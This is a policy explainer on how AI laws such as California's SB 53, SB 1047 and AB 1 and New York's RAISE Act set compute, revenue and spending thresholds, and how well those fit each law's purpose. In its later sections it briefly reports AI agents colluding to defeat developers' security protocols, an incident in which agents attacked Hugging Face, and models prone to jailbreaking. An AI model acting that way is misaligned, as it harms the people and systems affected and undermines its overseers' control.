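# Choosing regulatory thresholds for AI rules by their stated purpose

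## What is a regulatory threshold, and what does it mean to fit one to a purpose?

A regulatory threshold is a rule that compares a measured quantity with a fixed value and places extra legal duties on whoever exceeds it. Lawmakers in almost every field use thresholds, either to spare small organizations duties they could not manage or to focus a regulator's attention on the few organizations that matter most. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) gives an American example of each. A business with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue falls below the coverage threshold of the Fair Labor Standards Act and is exempt from its record-keeping duties. A bank with $250 billion or more in assets counts as systemically important under the Dodd-Frank Act, and the Federal Reserve watches it more closely.

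Thresholds entered AI policy in 2023, when an executive order by President Biden required reports on models whose training took more than a set amount of computing power. The European Union and several American states have since adopted their own. People still disagree about whether to measure computing power, company revenue, numbers of users or the results of safety tests. Governor Gavin Newsom requested the California report in September 2024, after vetoing an AI safety bill, and the final version appeared in June 2025. It advises lawmakers to start with a rule's purpose and choose a quantity that matches it. This advice is hard to follow, partly because the best-matching quantity is often one that nobody can measure in time.

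### The parts of a threshold

Anyone who writes a threshold chooses four things: a metric (the quantity to measure), a cut-off (the value at which duties begin), what the measurement applies to, and the duties themselves.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) combines a threshold for the computing power used to train a model with one for the revenue of the developer's corporate group. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the Act defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model (a general-purpose model that can power many applications) trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large frontier developer" is a developer of such a model that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only a developer that exceeds both thresholds must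 write, follow and publish a framework for managing frontier risks, the first duty listed in the law firm Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025).

Whether a threshold applies to a company, a service or a model can matter as much as the number it sets. One model can run inside a dozen services, and one service can switch between several models, so a figure of 45 million users means something different for each of the three.

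The weight of the duties attached to a threshold also matters, because stricter duties give developers more reason to game the metric. American financial institutions must report transactions above $10,000, and many people respond by splitting large sums into smaller ones. Toner and Fist, two policy researchers who summarized a series of expert workshops on regulating frontier AI, cite this example to warn that developers will likely find creative ways of counting computing power if stringent duties depend on the count. A metric that works for a short notification might therefore fail under a licensing regime.

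### FLOP and training compute

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one elementary calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, compares it to the number of times the beads move on an abacus. People easily confuse training compute with chip speed, which is measured in operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car has traveled. Chip speed would then be the reading on the speedometer.

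A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations. Ten thousand such chips running at full speed would take a little under four months.

There is less agreement on what the total should include. Estimates normally cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large general dataset, and leave out trial runs and later refinement. SB 53 includes later refinement through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. The EU's AI Act also includes the computing used to make synthetic training data. Neither total includes inference, the computing a finished model does to answer users, although for a widely used system this can far exceed the computing used in training.

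### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

Most risks vary smoothly, but a threshold divides them at a single point. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), of the legal research group Institute for Law & AI, compare this to a speed limit in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, comments they sent to the California writers in a personal capacity. They concede that setting a limit at 65 miles an hour rather than 66 is somewhat arbitrary, but governments set limits anyway.

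That sort of arbitrariness does little harm, but the speed limit also illustrates a worse problem. If the limit exists to prevent crashes, it is over-inclusive, meaning it covers people who pose little danger, such as a sober driver doing 70 on an empty, dry highway. It is also under-inclusive because it misses some dangerous drivers, such as an exhausted one doing 60 in fog. Moving the limit reduces one error but increases the other. If it were lowered to 55, the police could catch the exhausted driver, but they would also catch many more harmless ones. To reduce both errors at once, lawmakers would have to measure something more closely tied to danger, such as alertness, which is much harder to judge from the roadside than speed.

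Whether a speed limit is over-inclusive depends on its purpose. If the limit exists to save fuel, a sober driver doing 70 is one of the people it is meant to slow down. Fitting a threshold to a purpose means choosing a metric and cut-off that keep both over-inclusion and under-inclusion tolerable for that purpose. The same threshold can fit one purpose well and another badly.

In AI, the errors also grow over time, which Arnold and Bernardo expect to happen by default. Large systems may turn out to pose few risks yet stay covered, while models below the threshold gain abilities that merit attention as algorithms improve. Arnold and Bernardo consider it unfortunate but entirely plausible that both errors could occur at once.

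### Four families of metric

Bommasani and colleagues sort the candidates into four families and borrow an example for each from another field.

Developer-level metrics describe the company, for example by headcount or revenue. American workplace-safety rules partly exempt businesses with ten or fewer employees from keeping injury logs. Cost-level metrics describe what went into the model, such as training compute, money or energy. A loose parallel is the Clean Air Act, which requires permits for chemical plants and certain other facilities that could emit 100 tons of a regulated pollutant a year. The parallel is loose because a ton of pollutant is much closer to the harm than a computing operation is.

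Model-level metrics come from testing the finished product. Laboratories test whether children's products exceed the lead limit of 100 parts per million, and evaluators could similarly test whether a model finds software vulnerabilities. Impact-level metrics measure a product's reach. For example, the EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

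### Aligning the metric with the aim

The report's central advice is that policymakers should default to thresholds that "align with the regulatory intent". For example, a legislature that wants to encourage start-ups can exempt small businesses by headcount or revenue. If it wants to discourage the misuse of dangerous capabilities, it can sort developers by how their models perform on tests of those capabilities. If it is worried about large-scale disruption or harm from wide adoption, it can use a threshold based on impact.

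These pairings work because the metric is nearly the same as what the lawmaker cares about. Training compute is a much less direct measure of misuse risk than headcount is of size. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk. Definitions with nested proxies are particularly prone to drift from their purpose. One cause is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

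A quantity that suits one purpose may not suit another. Bommasani and colleagues suggest using headcount or revenue to protect start-ups, but they also caution against generic company-size metrics for AI rules. They point out that small organizations can build influential and potentially risky models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look small by headcount. A giant from another industry that is only trying out AI would look large. The two pieces of advice are consistent, because size is the right quantity for deciding which companies to spare but a poor one for finding dangerous models. A legislature that wants to do both must decide how to treat a small firm with a dangerous model.

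### Three practical tests

A metric can match a rule's purpose and still be useless if it can't be measured until after developers need to act. Suppose a legislature wants developers to screen their training data for material on making pathogens, and it picks the finished model's score on a biology test as the trigger. The score is available only after training, when it is too late to screen the data used to train that model.

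Bommasani and colleagues therefore add three practical considerations. The most important is determination time, which is when a quantity becomes known. Developers can estimate training compute before training starts because they have to budget for it. Test results are available only once there is a model to test, and impact can be measured only after release. A quantity that becomes known late leaves developers less time to prepare and cannot trigger duties that should already have begun.

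Measurability covers both how hard a quantity is to measure and whether there is an agreed method, since a rule can stall while people argue over how to count. External verifiability is whether anyone outside the company can check the result. An earlier AI policy in New York has been cited as a warning that a rule may fail through widespread "null compliance" when companies alone decide whether it applies to them.

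These considerations can justify a proxy, meaning a quantity that lawmakers measure because they cannot measure what matters directly or in time. The case for a proxy depends on when the duty applies. If it applies before or during training, only a quantity known before training can trigger it, however loosely that quantity tracks danger. If it applies at release, test results are available and the case for using compute as a proxy is weaker. A single law might sensibly use compute to trigger an early notice and test results to trigger safeguards later. Bommasani and colleagues take a similar view. They advise against using compute alone, and say that if lawmakers use it at all, it may work best as an inexpensive first filter for developers who may warrant a closer look.

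They do not grade revenue on these tests. It does well, mainly because accountants have long had rules for counting it.

| Metric | Known in time? | Easy to measure? | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Good: developers can estimate it before training | Fair: methods exist, but laws count different stages | Fair: data center operators can, most others cannot |
| Annual revenue | Good: the previous year's figure is already fixed | Good: standard accounting | Fair: auditors can, but private firms publish little |
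| Capability results | Poor for duties during training, fair for duties at release | Poor: experts have not agreed on which tests to trust | Good, if outsiders get access to the model |
| User counts | Poor: no figure exists until after release | Fair for a hosted service, poor for a model anyone can download | Poor to fair: outsiders depend largely on company data |

The "fair" rating for measuring compute summarizes two conflicting views. Bommasani and colleagues say compute has fairly authoritative measurement methods, whereas *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that no agreed standard exists. Both are probably right, because engineers can count operations well enough once a law specifies which ones to count. Arnold and Bernardo add that models typically differ in compute by orders of magnitude, so most developers will know which side of the threshold they are on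 whatever the method.

Compute and revenue get no poor marks in the table, which partly explains why legislators keep choosing them. But the table doesn't rate how well a metric tracks the risk. Arnold and Bernardo wanted the report to add that criterion and three others: how hard the metric is to evade, how clearly a company can predict whether the rule will apply to it, and whether the metric stays accurate as the technology changes. Fit would then be one of seven criteria, and a lawmaker could accept a looser fit in exchange for more clarity or robustness. The California report starts with fit and then adjusts for practicality, so a lawmaker using the longer list would likely settle on compute sooner than one following the report.

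California has since written close equivalents of the three tests into SB 53. By January 1, 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. It must aim for definitions that let developers know early whether the law covers them, are simple to apply, and can be verified by outside parties.

### When a law has several purposes

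Advice to align a threshold with a law's intent works best when the law has only one, and SB 53 has several on record. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, named transparency, protection against catastrophic damage, innovation and a level playing field among developers in a July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Governor Newsom's office spoke of building public trust when it announced his signature. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) see the law's aim as generating evidence about AI risks to inform later policy. They treat which companies it should cover as a question that is still open.

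The companies a threshold should cover would depend on which of these aims it serves. Keeping a level playing field would mean covering every serious rival. Gathering evidence would mean covering whoever makes novel models, since evidence from those models is the most valuable. Protecting against catastrophe would mean covering a tiny firm with a dangerous model, while encouraging innovation would be a reason to exempt that firm.

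It is best to start with the duties, because a threshold determines who bears them and they limit what the law can achieve. SB 53's main duties are to publish a framework, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. Apart from the requirement that large developers follow their own frameworks, these duties mostly produce information, which supports Singer, Bateman and colleagues' reading.

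A law's findings and definitions of harm then show what the information should be about. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by a Washington think tank, American bills define catastrophic risk as more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The EU also includes disrupted infrastructure, violations of rights and environmental harm. A count of users therefore fits the EU's rules more naturally than California's.

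Sponsors' statements deserve the least weight, since sponsors have to reassure both industry and worried voters in the same press release. They are more useful for explaining why a law covers no more than it does. In his release, Wiener described a bill that would cover only a few well-resourced companies and the most advanced models, which explains why it pairs revenue with compute.

SB 53 also gives a purpose for each of its definitions, in the clause that requires a yearly review. "Frontier model" should cover models at the frontier of AI development, and "large frontier developer" should cover frontier developers that are "well-resourced". This makes it easy to check whether a threshold fits its purpose, perhaps too easy, because the phrases name a target group without giving a reason for targeting it. A revenue cut-off will always fit the aim of reaching rich companies, but that doesn't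 show whether rich companies are the ones to worry about.

"Frontier" is ambiguous. Toner and Fist distinguish models at the cutting edge, which push into the unknown, from models above some level of riskiness. A law aimed at cutting-edge models needs a threshold that rises as the field advances, while a law aimed at risky models has to keep covering them long after they fall behind the state of the art. Toner and Fist think the cutting-edge definition is the more feasible basis for regulation, with duties that mainly help the government see what is coming.

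The distinction helps with a common complaint about the 10^26 figure. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, objects that the figure has no strong technical basis, and notes that no model on the market had crossed it when the Biden administration chose it. The objection is serious if the threshold is meant to separate dangerous models from safe ones, but a threshold meant to mark unexplored territory should be above any existing model. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* gives this second rationale, explaining that the most capable models had used at most half as much compute, so crossing the threshold would have been a significant step into the unknown. This defense weakens as more models cross it.

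A law concerned only with unfamiliar AI models could measure familiarity directly. The US Environmental Protection Agency already does something similar for chemicals. It keeps a list of substances manufactured in the country, and any substance not on the list counts as new and needs a license. An AI version would fit the law's purpose almost perfectly, but it would be awkward to run because an official would have to decide when a model had become familiar.

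Legislators can save later readers some of this work by including a purpose clause. Arnold and Bernardo recommend one that sets out the law's intended scope and the limits of any future update. One of their sample clauses would cover models that are the most advanced in at least one domain, or that materially increase a named risk. These criteria match Toner and Fist's two meanings, and meeting either is enough, so an agency applying the clause would still need two different measurements.

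### The dispute over compute in the public comments

The draft California report, posted in March 2025, received more than 60 submissions. Many respondents insisted that thresholds must change over time, and the report describes consensus on that point. Respondents disagreed about compute thresholds. Some called them useful and necessary, while others wanted the report to dismiss them more strongly because compute is a limited proxy for risk. Every comment on compute thresholds acknowledged that they have significant flaws.

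Arnold and Bernardo were supportive, with conditions. They preferred compute, combined with other metrics, to any measure of the developer, and they wanted the report to recommend capability tests alongside it. They also thought people spend too much effort arguing over cut-offs. If a threshold burdens some group too heavily, such as start-ups or open-source developers, they would often rather add a carve-out, a lighter tier of duties or an exemption procedure than change the number.

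The final report sharpened its criticism of thresholds that use compute alone, put more stress on updating, and kept its list of practical considerations at three. The final text and Arnold and Bernardo differ little on the role of compute, since both would accept it as a first filter. They differ more over how ready capability tests are to serve as the second stage. Arnold and Bernardo describe pairing compute with these tests as one of the most actionable ideas in the draft. Bommasani and colleagues call the tests promising but consider it unresolved which ones are trustworthy enough to carry legal weight.

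## How did American lawmakers arrive at training compute plus revenue?

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the threshold for reporting a model at 10^26 operations. American policymakers had been using that number for almost two years when Bommasani and colleagues advised lawmakers to start with a rule's purpose. The order aimed to make AI safe, secure and trustworthy, but its reporting requirement only obliged companies to supply information, such as how they protected their models and how safety tests had gone.

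The first model above that figure was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. President Trump had revoked the order a month earlier, before any released model had crossed its threshold. The order's drafters had meant the figure to apply only until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions. State legislators kept the number anyway and attached heavier duties to it.

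### SB 1047 adds a training cost

Senator Wiener made the first attempt with SB 1047 in 2024, a year before SB 53. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the bill was meant to make developers of powerful models, and the companies supplying their computing power, adopt safeguards to prevent critical harms. Before training a model, a developer would have needed cybersecurity protections and a way to shut the whole system down. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, and it could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Fines could have reached 10% of the model's computing cost, and 30% for a repeat offense.

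The bill covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. When critics called the bill onerous, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out that it affected only models costing over $100 million in computing power. Only the legislature could have changed that figure, though a new Board of Frontier Models could have updated other parts of the bill's scope by regulation.

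The compute and cost conditions overlap, because the computing cost of a training run is roughly the number of operations multiplied by the price of each. But that price falls as chips improve. Once 10^26 operations cost $60 million, a model could exceed the compute threshold and still fall outside the law because its training cost too little. The cost condition reassured people about the bill's burden, but over time it would have exempted increasingly powerful models from a law meant to prevent harm.

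Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, arguing that its threshold covered both too little and too much. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) reprints much of his message. He wrote that smaller, specialized models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous", so a law aimed at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill applied stringent standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not it was used in a high-risk setting.

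He thought the threshold left out some models that a law about preventing harm should cover and included some that it shouldn't. The first complaint supports measuring what a model can do, and the second supports looking at how people use it. California next added a test of the developer's revenue, which neither complaint supports.

### SB 53 gains a revenue test

Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, was much narrower and relied on making developers disclose how they manage catastrophic risks. An early version set its threshold by compute alone. In a statement the California Legislature published with that version, Wiener said the bill would apply only to companies that had trained a model with 10^26 operations. He added that these companies were spending hundreds of millions of dollars to train the most advanced models. Compute was therefore a proxy for a company's wealth as well as for technical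 novelty.

On July 16, 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) added an annual revenue threshold of $100 million to the definition of a large developer, alongside the compute threshold, "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". This is the clearest case in the bill's history of legislators choosing a metric for a stated reason. That reason concerns which developers can bear the duties, not which models are dangerous.

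The same amendments added capability thresholds, the kind of measure implied by Newsom's complaint about small models. The thresholds applied only to developers the law already covered, who had to set them for their own models and disclose when a model exceeded them. This requirement would never apply to a small company's specialized model, however dangerous it was.

### The September 2025 amendments

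Wiener then changed the bill again on the Assembly floor, so it went back to committee for a hearing on September 11. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed thirteen ways he had narrowed it and said they were all meant to address opposition concerns. The changes raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covered. They also removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

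Accounts differ slightly on who did the bargaining. Wiener told the committee that he had worked intensively with stakeholders, "including the administration", according to a CalMatters hearing transcript. That made the governor's office, which had vetoed his last bill, a party to the negotiations. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributed the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the tech industry. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and three other business associations opposed it unless Wiener amended it. Anthropic supported it. None of these accounts explains why lawmakers chose $500 million as the revenue figure.

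A threshold that comes out of bargaining can still fit a law's purpose. The committee wanted a revenue test so that stricter duties would fall on "better-resourced" developers, and a company with $500 million in revenue certainly qualifies. But the test can miss well-resourced developers whose revenue falls between the old figure and the new one. A company that has $200 million in revenue and spends hundreds of millions on training must be relying largely on investors' money. It has ample resources, but SB 53 gives it the lighter duties.

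A parent company's revenue counts because the revenue test includes affiliates, which the text in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines by direct or indirect control. A start-up owned by a technology giant is therefore large from its first day, while one in which the giant holds a minority stake, without control, has to reach $500 million in revenue by itself.

The compute threshold remained in the bill after the bargaining. Wiener told the committee that he chose 10^26 to be consistent with SB 1047. By then, the same number had been used first in an order about early notice, then in a bill about preventing harm, and then in a bill about transparency.

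### Who can revise the definitions

The earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust the law's scope by regulation, much as SB 1047 would have let the Board of Frontier Models do. Under the final version, the Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations, which take effect only if the legislature passes a new law.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave good reasons for a review. As training becomes more efficient, developers may need less compute to build a model capable of catastrophic harm, and compute may not remain the best proxy for that risk. The department can therefore recommend criteria based on a model's capabilities, as well as new figures for compute or revenue. But these reasons favor revising the definitions quickly, so they count against taking that power from an official who could have revised them without a vote. The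 only explanation for that change is the one about opposition concerns.

In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that DeepSeek's latest models fell below the training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested them and found them far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety limits) than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A compute threshold can therefore miss a model that government testers already consider unusually easy to misuse, though these results don't prove that the models could cause a catastrophe.

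### Which duties fall on which developers

SB 53 has two tiers, separated by a revenue test. A company counts as a frontier developer once it starts a training run for which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations, so its duties can begin before the model exists.

| Subject | All frontier developers | Additional duties for large ones |
|---|---|---|
| Report on each new frontier model | Basic facts, such as release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
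| Critical safety incidents | Report to the state within 15 days, and to an authority within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | None |
| Public statements | Nothing materially false or misleading about catastrophic risk | Nothing materially false or misleading about following their own framework |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation against safety staff who report serious dangers | An anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates |
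| Safety framework | None | Write it, follow it, publish it and review it every year |
| Risks from using models internally | None | Send the state a summary, normally every three months |

The basic report requires little that a company would not put on a product page. Nearly everything that reveals how a developer handles danger is in the right-hand column, so the revenue test determines what the public learns about that subject. It also determines who can be fined, since the Act's civil penalty applies to large frontier developers. The committee called that penalty much more lenient than those in SB 1047.

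Wiener told the committee that the law's whistleblower protection also applies to models below the compute threshold. Because the law protects employees of frontier developers, he presumably meant that they can report dangers from any of their company's models. The law would not protect employees of a company that has never trained a frontier model.

Senators approved the final version of SB 53 by 29 votes to 8 on September 13, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and it became law on September 29. A year earlier, Newsom had vetoed another bill partly because size was a poor guide to danger, yet SB 53 uses two measures of size, training compute and revenue. Its lighter duties make the two decisions less inconsistent. He had objected to stringent standards for large systems, and SB 53 sets no standards of its own, so covering a harmless model does little damage. The law did not resolve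 his worry about small, specialized models, because even light duties provide no information about models it does not cover.

### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, before California's SB 53 reached its final form. The two bills had similar purposes and defined the risks in similar ways. RAISE would require developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It was stricter than SB 53 about timing and penalties, giving developers 72 hours to report an incident and setting fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat.

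The RAISE Act's original threshold resembled the one in SB 1047. According to the Center for Data Innovation, it combined a training threshold similar to California's with a floor of $100 million in computing costs. The original fines of $10 million and $30 million also match SB 1047's rates of 10% and 30% for a model that cost exactly $100 million. It looks as though New York's drafters worked from the vetoed California bill, though the match could be a coincidence.

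They had added their own provision covering distilled models. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, and the smaller model can reproduce much of the larger one's behavior at a fraction of the cost. The provision partly answered Newsom's point about small models, because it based coverage on where a model's abilities came from as well as on its training compute.

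Amendments in March 2026 adopted California's language for New York's definition, removing both the cost floor and the coverage of distilled models. Dropping the cost floor broadened the definition slightly, because a low training cost no longer exempted models above 10^26 operations. Dropping distilled models narrowed it, and that change matters more if the purpose is to prevent catastrophes. The Center for Data Innovation's account doesn't mention any finding that distilled models are safe.

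Illinois SB 315 uses the same definition. CalMatters reported in December 2026 that New York and Illinois had both used SB 53 as a blueprint (republished by Lost Coast Outpost as *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?*, 2026). The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, so New York and Illinois copied the type of duty as well as the numerical threshold.

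States have good reasons to copy each other's thresholds. A developer can find out once whether it is covered, and a state with few AI specialists can borrow another's work. But agreement among three states is weak evidence that the threshold is right, because two of them copied the third instead of studying the question independently. The third had taken the 10^26 compute figure from a revoked executive order and arrived at the $500 million revenue figure by bargaining. The copying was also incomplete. CSIS compared state bills up to June 2026 and still found disagreement over key definitions and scope.

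The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft from members of the House, also copies California's definition. One of its purposes, which no state law could have, is to replace a patchwork of state rules with a federal framework. For three years after enactment, it would override state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Nobody had formally introduced the draft by early December 2026. If Congress passed it as written, California's definition could apply nationwide, while California would lose much of its power to change its approach.

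### California reconsiders

By the fall of 2026, California's government no longer thought transparency was enough. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom issued in September, cites apparent attempts by individuals to make bioweapons with AI products, as well as AI agents that worked, sometimes together, to defeat their developers' security protocols. Newsom convened a group of experts to recommend changes to the state's safety laws.

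The recommendations came on November 18. In *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the governor's office proposed that California set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Under the proposal, the state could also order the emergency shutdown of a model and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. These duties to prevent harm are much closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. Wiener told CalMatters that the governor's change of course was "a 'Welcome to the team' situation", though Newsom has said that his veto of SB 1047 was the right decision at the time.

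The announcement gives no figure for compute or revenue. It promises baseline standards for "all AI developers", which, taken literally, would include the start-ups that the revenue test was meant to exempt. It also mentions oversight for "powerful" models, so the governor's office may have intended some of the duties for a narrower group, though drafters would still have to decide which models count as powerful.

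On December 7, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee that handled SB 53, introduced AB 1 to amend it. The bill would keep SB 53's two tiers but change the metric for the upper one. A large frontier developer would be one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development (Bauer-Kahan, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act*, 2026). The bill would also lower the compute threshold to 10^25 operations, according to *RTFB*, Mowshowitz's (2026) commentary on the text.

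The stated reason for the upper tier has hardly changed. Bauer-Kahan says these developers "have the resources to meet" the strongest requirements. A spending threshold covers some companies with those resources that a revenue threshold would miss, including the investor-funded developer with $200 million in sales. It also excludes a rich company that has barely begun frontier research, which a revenue threshold alone cannot do. This is an entity-based trigger, meaning that it depends on the company's activities as a whole rather than on a single model.

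Lawmakers have applied the same $100 million threshold to different quantities. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act applied it to the cost of training a model, the July 2025 version of SB 53 to a company's revenue, and AB 1 to a year of research spending. These quantities can differ several times over for the same developer. Lawmakers seem to have been comfortable with $100 million as a threshold and then argued about what it should measure.

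AB 1's heavier duties include reporting incidents within 24 hours and accepting evaluators whom the state places inside large developers. The bill would also let the state issue emergency orders, and a companion bill, SB 27, would let the state limit how much computing power developers use for AI research. Bauer-Kahan's main argument for AB 1 is that SB 53 may not have required reports of recent incidents, including one in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

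That argument supports only some of the bill. OpenAI was already a large frontier developer under SB 53, so neither a lower compute threshold nor a spending test would have changed its duties. The problem is more likely in how SB 53 defines an incident. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and one of the September 2025 amendments had limited certain categories of incident to those that result in actual harm. AB 1 addresses this by requiring reports of loss-of-control incidents like those of the summer. It would also lower the bar for catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one, according to the Lost Coast Outpost article.

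Much of AB 1 would reverse concessions Wiener made in September 2025. Evaluators inside the companies would go further than the audits he dropped, incidents would no longer need to cause injury, and the threshold for a large developer would again be $100 million, though it would apply to a different quantity. Encode and the Secure AI Project, which sponsored SB 53, are also sponsoring AB 1. Wiener now wants a lower threshold for the companies that must write safety plans and report incidents. AB 1 can start moving through the legislature in January 2027, and its opponents can then bargain over the numbers.

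## Which metric protects small firms?

California's legislators added a revenue test to SB 53 to avoid overburdening start-ups. It is harder to say which AI developers are small, although protecting small firms looks like the easiest purpose to match with a metric because accountants already measure company size. A laboratory can have forty employees, no sales and a billion dollars in the bank, and lawmakers have to decide whether it counts as small.

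### Why rules cost small firms more

Much of the cost of complying with a rule doesn't grow with the company. A safety framework takes roughly as long to write for a model with a thousand users as for one with a hundred million. ACT's *What European Startups and SMEs Should Know* (2026), a briefing from a trade association for small developers, cites EU impact assessments that estimate the cost of compliance for a single high-risk product at hundreds of thousands of euros. (High-risk products under the EU's AI Act include software for recruitment and credit scoring.) A cost of €300,000 is 15% of a year's sales for a company that sells €2 million, and 0.015% for one that sells €2 billion. The larger company probably also has lawyers on staff already.

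Other costs grow with the business, since a developer with more users will usually have more incidents to investigate and report. These costs weigh about equally on firms of every size, so they are a poor reason for an exemption. The case for exempting small firms is strongest for duties that consist mainly of documents, audits and legal advice.

### Four measures of size

Legislators have tried to distinguish small firms from large ones by headcount, revenue, training cost and training compute. Each metric classes some small firms as large and some large firms as small.

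| Measure | Small firms it burdens | Rich firms it spares |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount | Firms with many staff and thin margins | Laboratories with few staff and a lot of funding |
| Annual revenue | Young firms whose computing bills swallow their sales | Laboratories that live on investors' money |
| Training cost | Start-ups that spend most of their funding on one model | Large companies that build on free models |
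| Training compute | The same start-ups, and more of them as chips get cheaper | Large companies that only adapt other people's models |

Headcount is a better threshold metric for companies that use AI than for those that develop it. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25-318* (2025), a proposal to amend the state's law on AI in decisions such as hiring and lending, would have exempted some employers from certain duties based on how many full-time staff they had. An employer with 20 workers makes few hiring decisions, so its headcount gives some indication of how many people its software could treat unfairly. The number of people who use a developer's model has very little to do with the developer's headcount.

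Compute becomes a worse measure of a firm's size over time. As computing gets cheaper, more small companies can afford a training run of 10^26 operations, so a fixed cut-off exempts fewer of them each year. Appenzeller and Perault (2025) make this objection in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*. Both work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture-capital firm that invests in AI start-ups and stands to gain from rules that exempt them. As an example, they cite a 2023 proposal by the campaign group Pause AI to require government approval for any model with more than a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Two years later, most commercial models were above that line. But the proposal counted parameters instead of operations and set a very low cut-off, so it is weak evidence of how quickly training runs of 10^26 operations will become common.

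### The cost of one model

Only a company with a lot of money can spend a lot on training, but Appenzeller and Perault argue that training cost fails as a measure of a company's size because several companies now share the work of building a model. One might pay for pre-training, another for refining the model on curated examples, and a third for reinforcement learning, in which the model improves through feedback on its answers. If a developer spends $10 million refining a model that cost someone else $40 million to pre-train, a regulator could put the cost at $10 million or $50 million.

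Their main example is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek began with V3, its own open model, and used reinforcement learning to train it to write out its reasoning step by step. It then selected about a million of these worked solutions and used them to fine-tune Llama 70B, an open model that Meta had built and given away.

Appenzeller and Perault estimate that the last step alone cost less than $1,000. The research behind the worked solutions very likely cost millions. Adding all of Meta's and DeepSeek's spending on research and development for the underlying models brings the total to about $1 billion, at least a million times the lowest figure.

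The lowest figure is plausible. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter per token (a word or piece of a word). Training a model with 70 billion parameters on a million solutions of 1,000 tokens each would therefore take about 4 × 10^20 operations. A single chip performing 10^15 operations a second could do that in about five days. Longer solutions might raise the cost above $1,000, but it would still be far below a cut-off of $100 million.

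Much of the range disappears once a law specifies whose spending counts. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes that a developer count everything it spends on a project, including failed attempts and any larger model it trains as a teacher, but not resources that others give away. Under the proposal, regulators could still count free resources that the developer itself released recently, for example in the previous six months, so that a company couldn't publish a half-finished model and then treat it as free.

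Under these rules, DeepSeek would leave out the cost of Llama. It would count the research on the worked solutions, and probably V3 as well, since it had released V3 only a few weeks earlier. A start-up that fine-tuned Llama on free data would count only the fine-tuning.

Whether a company that builds on an open model should count the cost of training that model depends on the threshold's purpose. A law meant to spare small firms should leave it out, because the company's own spending reflects what it could afford. A law about dangerous models should include it, since anyone who downloads a free model also gets its abilities. Casper and colleagues note that regulators may want separate treatment for models built on an open model that already exceeds the threshold, and that SB 1047 had a provision of this kind.

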